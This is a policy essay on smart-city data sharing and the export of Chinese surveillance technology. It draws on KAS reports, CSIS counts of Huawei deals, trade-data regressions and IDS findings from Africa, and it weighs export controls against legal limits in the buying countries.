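Half of São Paulo's cameras are private, so its police already depend on data that companies and households collect. KAS's Rule of Law Programme Asia examined this kind of dependence in a 90-page report with Singapore Management University (SMU), which it presented in March 2024, according to a notice from SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance (2024). Berenika Drazewska, who had been a research fellow at KAS, wrote the report with Mark Findlay, who had been a research fellow at the SMU centre.

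*Smart cities should be people-centric, but is that really the case?* (Drazewska, 2023) had set out the project's concerns a year earlier. Smart cities depend on data they extract from residents in bulk, and technology companies profit from it, so Drazewska called for the companies to be more accountable. Her best example is Quayside, a sensor-filled development in Toronto that failed after its planners disregarded residents' worries about data. Forest City in Malaysia, more than 95 per cent empty when she wrote, is less relevant because its neighbours complained about housing, jobs and damage to the coast.

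Drazewska and Findlay, in *Mass Data Sharing in Smart Cities*, study how public agencies and private companies share data and how this affects residents. IDSD's *A DSD approach to the challenges of mass data sharing*, a summary from a network that promotes the report's preferred remedy, traces the problem to the pandemic, when governments merged public and private data to track people's movements. They did not dismantle the surveillance when the emergency ended. Some of the merged data now supports "super-apps", which put many public services in one place. Private firms often run these apps.

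Several of the report's cases come from health and education, where new services were built on the pandemic systems. Residents who want these services have little choice but to hand over their data. Often nothing effective stops an organisation from reusing the data for another purpose, and neither residents nor providers may know the extent of the reuse. The result can be a detailed record of where a person goes, learns and gets treatment, even without cameras or police.

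As a remedy, Drazewska and Findlay propose digital self-determination, which means that people take part in decisions about how data about them is used. They want this to happen in "trusted data spaces", where everyone with a stake in the data shares it responsibly. Under this model, if a private firm running a city's school app wanted to use attendance records to sell tutoring, parents would learn of the plan beforehand and have a say in it.

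The authors hope to gain the benefits of sharing without compromising anyone's interests. That seems too hopeful, because the firm wants to sell tutoring and some parents want it to leave their children alone. A parent who can refuse only by giving up the school app has almost no bargaining power. Participation would require a legal right to refuse the extra use without losing the service, and a ban on reusing the data for unrelated purposes. Data protection law can provide both, so part of the answer is more conventional than the new model. The police are a harder case, since they will sometimes have good reason to want the data and will not want to consult the suspect. A court order for a named person and a specific purpose would suit that case better than negotiation.

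On its page for *Mass Data Sharing in Smart Cities*, the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS) calls the approach innovative and expects it to foster trust and accountability. This praise for the publication is more favorable than a disclaimer, but it does not commit KAS to a policy.

### Civic space where the law is part of the problem

Digital self-determination assumes a government that is willing to bargain with its citizens. *Civic Space and Rule of Law in Asia*, the Konrad Adenauer Foundation programme's 2026 study, includes some governments that are not. It covers Cambodia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore and Indonesia, and treats AI alongside media freedom, land rights and the criminalisation of dissent. It also examines when law works as a tool of accountability, control or negotiation. Its recommendations are specific to each context, which is sensible for such different countries.

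The distinction between accountability and control matters for surveillance. Where officials ignore a good privacy law, better courts and regulators may make them comply. In Myanmar, enforcing the military's surveillance laws more faithfully would make matters worse. Human Rights Myanmar, an advocacy group, reports that since the 2021 coup the military has used AI-powered cameras and spyware to hunt journalists, human rights defenders and political activists, and has written repressive laws to legitimise this.

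This is digital authoritarianism. Procurement rules and data spaces do little to stop a government that wants the abuse. Outsiders have more influence over which cameras and software such a government gets.

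## Chinese surveillance exports and export controls

Sebastian Weise, who worked for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung first on innovation policy and later on digital democracy, has argued twice that China spreads its way of governing along with its technology. In *Invented in China* (2020), an article for the foundation's foreign policy magazine, he writes that China and Russia export technology "together with their model of order". He names Ethiopia, Ecuador, South Africa, Bolivia, Egypt, Rwanda, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia as recipients.

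Weise's "model" is a state that uses AI to watch people cheaply, lets markets develop the technology and claims "cyber sovereignty", the right to control the internet inside its borders. The legal part is probably the easiest to copy, and camera sales don't measure its spread, because a government can pass a Chinese-style security law without buying any equipment.

The list of recipients is weak evidence. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, whereas South Africa has competitive elections and independent courts, and Weise does not explain what either took from China. He also describes China's social credit system as a points score covering every citizen, company and NGO, but China has no single national score for citizens. The system consists mostly of blacklists (for people who ignore court judgments, for example), rules for companies and local trials. It is hard to tell whether a model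 has spread if the description of the original is wrong.

Weise's chapter in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The (More) Defensive Democracy* (2023), a book of essays on threats to democracy, makes the narrower claim that China exports its model and technology to "other authoritarian states". This claim is easier to defend but less alarming, because a government that is already authoritarian has less to learn from China. According to the foreword, a KAS working group critically examined all the essays, so the chapter has somewhat more of the foundation's backing than a signed magazine article.

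Neither text follows a sale from contract to consequences. Weise names no buyer of surveillance systems in Central Asia or the Western Balkans, and for Africa and Latin America he gives little more than country names. The closest KAS comes to a case study is the sentence on Ecuador in Diálogo Político.

### Ecuador's ECU-911

ECU-911 handles Ecuador's emergency calls and street cameras. The Diálogo Político article lists a 2019 New York Times piece about the system in its references. According to the newspaper's investigation that April, the Chinese companies Huawei and CEIEC, which is state-controlled, supplied most of the system from 2011, and Chinese loans helped pay for it. By 2019 it had about 4,300 cameras and 16 monitoring centres with more than 3,000 staff.

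The reporters found that the footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had followed and intimidated opponents of Rafael Correa, president until 2017. The agency's access to the footage is the best-supported part of the story. What agents did with the footage is harder to establish, because watching it leaves few traces.

This kind of spying does not need facial recognition. An agent who knows where a journalist lives can watch the feed from the nearest camera and note who visits. A ban on face-matching software would therefore not have protected Ecuador's journalists. They needed a rule that barred the intelligence agency from using the camera network, and someone independent to check that the agency obeyed it.

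### Who buys from Huawei

Researchers have tried counting sales to find out whether a model is spreading, since evidence from one country cannot show this. Their totals depend heavily on what they count. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* (Hicks, 2022), a rapid review for the British government, reports estimates that more than 100 countries had bought Chinese smart city technology by 2019. Estimates for the AI surveillance parts alone ranged from 47 to 65 countries.

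*Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 73 Huawei agreements in 52 countries. Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin compiled them from company material, government websites and news reports up to September 2019. The count includes memorandums of understanding and deals with private companies, so some of the agreements may never have led to cameras being installed on streets.

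Of these agreements, 71 per cent were in countries that the American organisation Freedom House rated "partly free" (44 per cent) or "not free" (27 per cent). In its 2018 survey, Freedom House rated about 30 per cent of all countries partly free and 25 per cent not free. Huawei's agreements were thus hardly more common in the least free countries than one would expect by chance, but they were overrepresented in partly free ones, where a surveillance system could plausibly push a country towards authoritarianism and where courts and newspapers may still be able to restrain its use.

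Middle-income countries accounted for 71 per cent of the agreements, and CSIS found that a country's income predicted a purchase about as well as its level of freedom did. Bulelani Jili's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (DFRLab, 2023) also looks at demand, using Kenya, South Africa and Uganda. Jili objects to accounts that treat African governments as passive recipients, because they actively seek out Chinese firms to build public security systems.

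Chinese surveillance systems may deliver less than buyers expect. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 per cent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its systems covered. But Kenya's police reported a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, the two cities with the equipment. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. Huawei also claimed in a presentation that its system had raised "citizen satisfaction" from 60.2 to 98.3 per cent in an unnamed city. Disappointed customers may still find it too expensive to switch suppliers. Weise describes this problem in Germany, where Chinese suppliers were so embedded in the mobile networks that excluding them from 5G would have meant rebuilding much of the infrastructure.

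### What trade data show about a spreading model

CSIS studied only one company, so it could not compare sellers. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues built a much larger dataset of 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. They started with the bibliography of a Carnegie Endowment report, searched the websites and news coverage of the companies it named, and then did the same for 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. Software picked out possible deals, and research assistants checked them.

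China made 250 of the deals and the United States 215. Of the smart city deals, China made the most, with 158, followed by Germany with 124.

A big exporter sells a lot of everything, so the raw totals do not show that China specialises in surveillance. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics, among the 100 largest economies. In simplified form, they estimated:

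link = β₀ + β₁ China + β₂ AI + β₃ (China × AI) + controls

*Link* is 1 if one country sold a given technology to another and 0 if it did not. *China* is 1 when the seller is China, *AI* is 1 when the technology is surveillance AI, and the controls include distance and the size of both economies. The estimate for β₂ was −0.356, so exporters other than China were 35.6 percentage points less likely to have sold a country surveillance AI than another advanced technology. The estimate for β₃ was 0.474, so China was 11.8 points more likely to have sold surveillance AI (0.474 − 0.356). The average exporter sells very little of this technology, so the United States is a fairer comparison. Its β₃ was still more than 10 points below China's.

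Relative to its other technology exports, China was also about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy. The difference for the United States was close to zero. Chinese aid did not explain the pattern.

However, the paper's averages put China's role in proportion:

| Average number of surveillance AI deals per buying country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
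|---|---|---|
| From all sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

China accounts for about 26 per cent of the deals in weak democracies and autocracies, compared with 9 per cent in strong democracies. Even in the first group, about three quarters of the deals were with other suppliers.

The paper finds that weak democracies and autocracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to make a Chinese surveillance deal in a year when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much a figure varies). It finds no such link for strong democracies, for American surveillance AI or for China's other technologies. This suggests that some governments buy Chinese systems because people are protesting. However, the estimate is only just distinguishable from chance, and public contracts often take longer than a year to arrange, so the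 finding needs confirmation.

Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections. Beraja and colleagues think the imports and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control, so they do not conclude that one caused the other. Elections also got worse where such governments bought from the United States, which supports this interpretation, although that estimate is less precise.

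They also report that only 1 of 21 heavier importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 lighter ones. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine if the imports made no difference.

### Africa

The working paper *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* studies the effects of Huawei's technology transfers to Africa, which has received nearly half of the company's global total. It uses several statistical methods meant to separate the effect of a transfer from that of the kind of government receiving it. In autocracies, which account for 81 per cent of the African transfers, Huawei's technology made digital surveillance, internet shutdowns and targeted repression easier. In democracies, it may have slightly reduced human rights abuses, though that result is less consistent.

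Gagliardone (2020) reached a different conclusion for the South African Institute of International Affairs. He examined trends in Chinese support for African communications, as well as individual countries, and found that more Chinese money had not led to more authoritarianism or to wider adoption of a "Chinese model" of the internet. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A government can use a Huawei system to find and jail more critics without building anything like China's national internet filter. That would be serious repression but not a copy of China's system of government, so it supports a weaker claim than Weise's.

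The most recent evidence is a March 2026 report by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute, on 11 African countries: Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi led the research. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reported that these countries have spent more than US$2 billion on surveillance technology, including over $470 million by Nigeria. Chinese companies supplied all eleven, according to Nyabiage in the South China Morning Post.

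According to ADF, a magazine of the US military's Africa Command, the IDS researchers concluded that governments used the systems mainly to monitor activists and stifle opposition, not to reduce crime. The US military has an obvious interest in that message. The IDS finding that is hardest to dismiss is Roberts's statement that none of the 11 governments had tried to measure whether its system worked. As a result, neither the governments nor their critics can show whether the $2 billion spent on the systems reduced crime.

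The IDS study documents abuse of Chinese systems but cannot establish that they are more prone to abuse, because it has no comparison group of countries that bought elsewhere or bought nothing. Hicks found little direct evidence on that point. She did find plenty of evidence that surveillance technology from other countries supports authoritarian control, and that British companies also sell it mostly to illiberal governments. According to almost all the reports in her review, whether a government uses the technology for repression depends mainly on the quality of governance in the buying country.

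Hicks also found no reports of the Chinese state pressing countries to buy, and some officials said they had felt no pressure. The IDS researchers describe a subtler influence, in which Chinese lenders offer large loans on condition that the borrower spends them on Chinese technology and services. A government with no other offer can refuse, but it will probably not get the cameras any other way. These terms fall far short of Beijing imposing its system of government, but they mean that the choice of supplier often depends on who provides the credit, and European export licences do not change that.

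### Export controls

In his 2020 article, Weise suggested adding digital mass surveillance systems to existing national and international export control regimes. He also wanted governments to discuss these systems in talks on arms control in cyberspace, and to consider bringing facial recognition into the international human rights framework, which already has institutions for putting pressure on governments. These are one staff member's proposals, not KAS policy. He presented them as options for debate and did not specify which products would need a licence.

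The obvious international regime is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or other sensitive uses. China is not a member. Russia, one of the two countries Weise wants to contain, is a member and could block the change because the arrangement works by consensus.

The EU acted on its own a year later with its 2021 dual-use regulation. This has a special rule for "cyber-surveillance items", products specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring or extracting data from information and telecommunication systems. Some of these products are on a control list and always need a licence to leave the EU. An unlisted product needs one if the authorities warn the exporter that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter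 that discovers such a risk through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether the product needs a licence.

The definition fits spyware much better than a safe city system. According to European Commission guidelines from 2024, it generally doesn't cover ordinary cameras filming public spaces. It can cover facial recognition software, for instance if the software analyses stored video, but only if it was specially designed for covert surveillance. A company selling visible cameras therefore has a good argument that it needs no licence under this rule, even though an intelligence agency can use those cameras secretly, as Ecuador's reportedly did.

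The larger limit is that the regulation binds only exporters in the EU, so Huawei needs no European licence to ship a system from China to Zimbabwe. American controls reach a little further. In 2019 the United States put Huawei, the camera maker Hikvision and the facial recognition company SenseTime on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them goods or software covered by American export rules. For Huawei, Washington later extended the licence requirement to some chips made abroad with American technology.

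| Rule | Who has to obey it | Effect on a Huawei sale to an African city |
|---|---|---|
| EU dual-use regulation | Exporters in the EU | None, unless the system needs a controlled European part |
| US Entity List | Suppliers of goods and software under American export rules | Can make the system harder or dearer to build, but does not ban the sale |
| Law in the buying country | The police and agencies that use the system | Can restrict how they use it, whoever made it |

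Weise saw leverage in China's dependence on Western technology and singled out semiconductors as a weakness. This supports controlling the most advanced chips more than it supports trying to stop street cameras, which can be useful with much simpler chips.

In the 2023 book, Weise moved away from surveillance controls and proposed a Technology Council of Democracies, with members from Europe, the Americas, Asia and Africa, to cooperate on key technologies and digital policy. He also wanted democracies to use free trade agreements more strategically. The council could be useful here if it helped African and Latin American buyers finance alternatives to tied Chinese loans, but Weise does not propose that.

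European export controls could still do some good, given Germany's 124 smart city deals. Germany can require its own companies to check what a buyer intends to do, which it cannot require of Huawei. Not all of the German deals were sinister, or even sales to governments that spy on their citizens. The German deals in Beraja and colleagues' data include a sale to China of Bosch security equipment for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao.

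### Rules in the buying country

*Biometrics in Belgrade*, a study by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the foundation close to Germany's Greens, reports that Serbia has enough Huawei equipment to cover practically all of the capital's public spaces. Serbia's data protection commissioner criticised the project for lacking a legal framework, according to Biometric Update's *Huawei smart city projects meet facial recognition block, lawsuit from partner*. Public pressure has since made it harder for the government to switch on the biometric functions. This protection is fragile because the equipment is already in place and a later government may face less resistance.

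Most of the African countries in the IDS study have weaker safeguards. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* reports that almost none has a dedicated law on public cameras, facial recognition or AI. None gives citizens an adequate way to get redress for errors or abuse.

Better procurement rules would help with prices and maintenance, but governments can also receive cameras as gifts, which may involve no competitive tender. Ellis's *Persecución a opositores y perpetuar regímenes autoritarios* describes how Uruguay began in 2019 to install the first of 2,100 cameras donated by China for Uruguay's borders with Argentina and Brazil. Rules on how cameras are used are therefore more important, and they should apply equally to cameras that a city bought, borrowed money for or received free.

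For a system like ECU-911, such a law would name every agency that may receive footage and require a court order before an intelligence officer follows a particular person. It would also make the operator log who watched which camera, and let an independent inspector examine the logs and the network connections. The inspector needs to check the connections because an agency with a secret second feed will not appear in the operator's logs. A rule on the origin of the equipment, like the one in Germany's Federal Police Act, can reduce the risk of a foreign supplier getting access to the data, but it does not stop the country's own officials from misusing the data.

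These laws work only where somebody can enforce them against the government. That is realistic in many of the partly free countries where Huawei does much of its business, but much less so in the autocracies that received four fifths of its transfers to Africa. Refusing to sell is one of the few tools outsiders have for dealing with those governments. A European refusal would keep European companies out of the abuse, but the buyer could often order a similar system from China.
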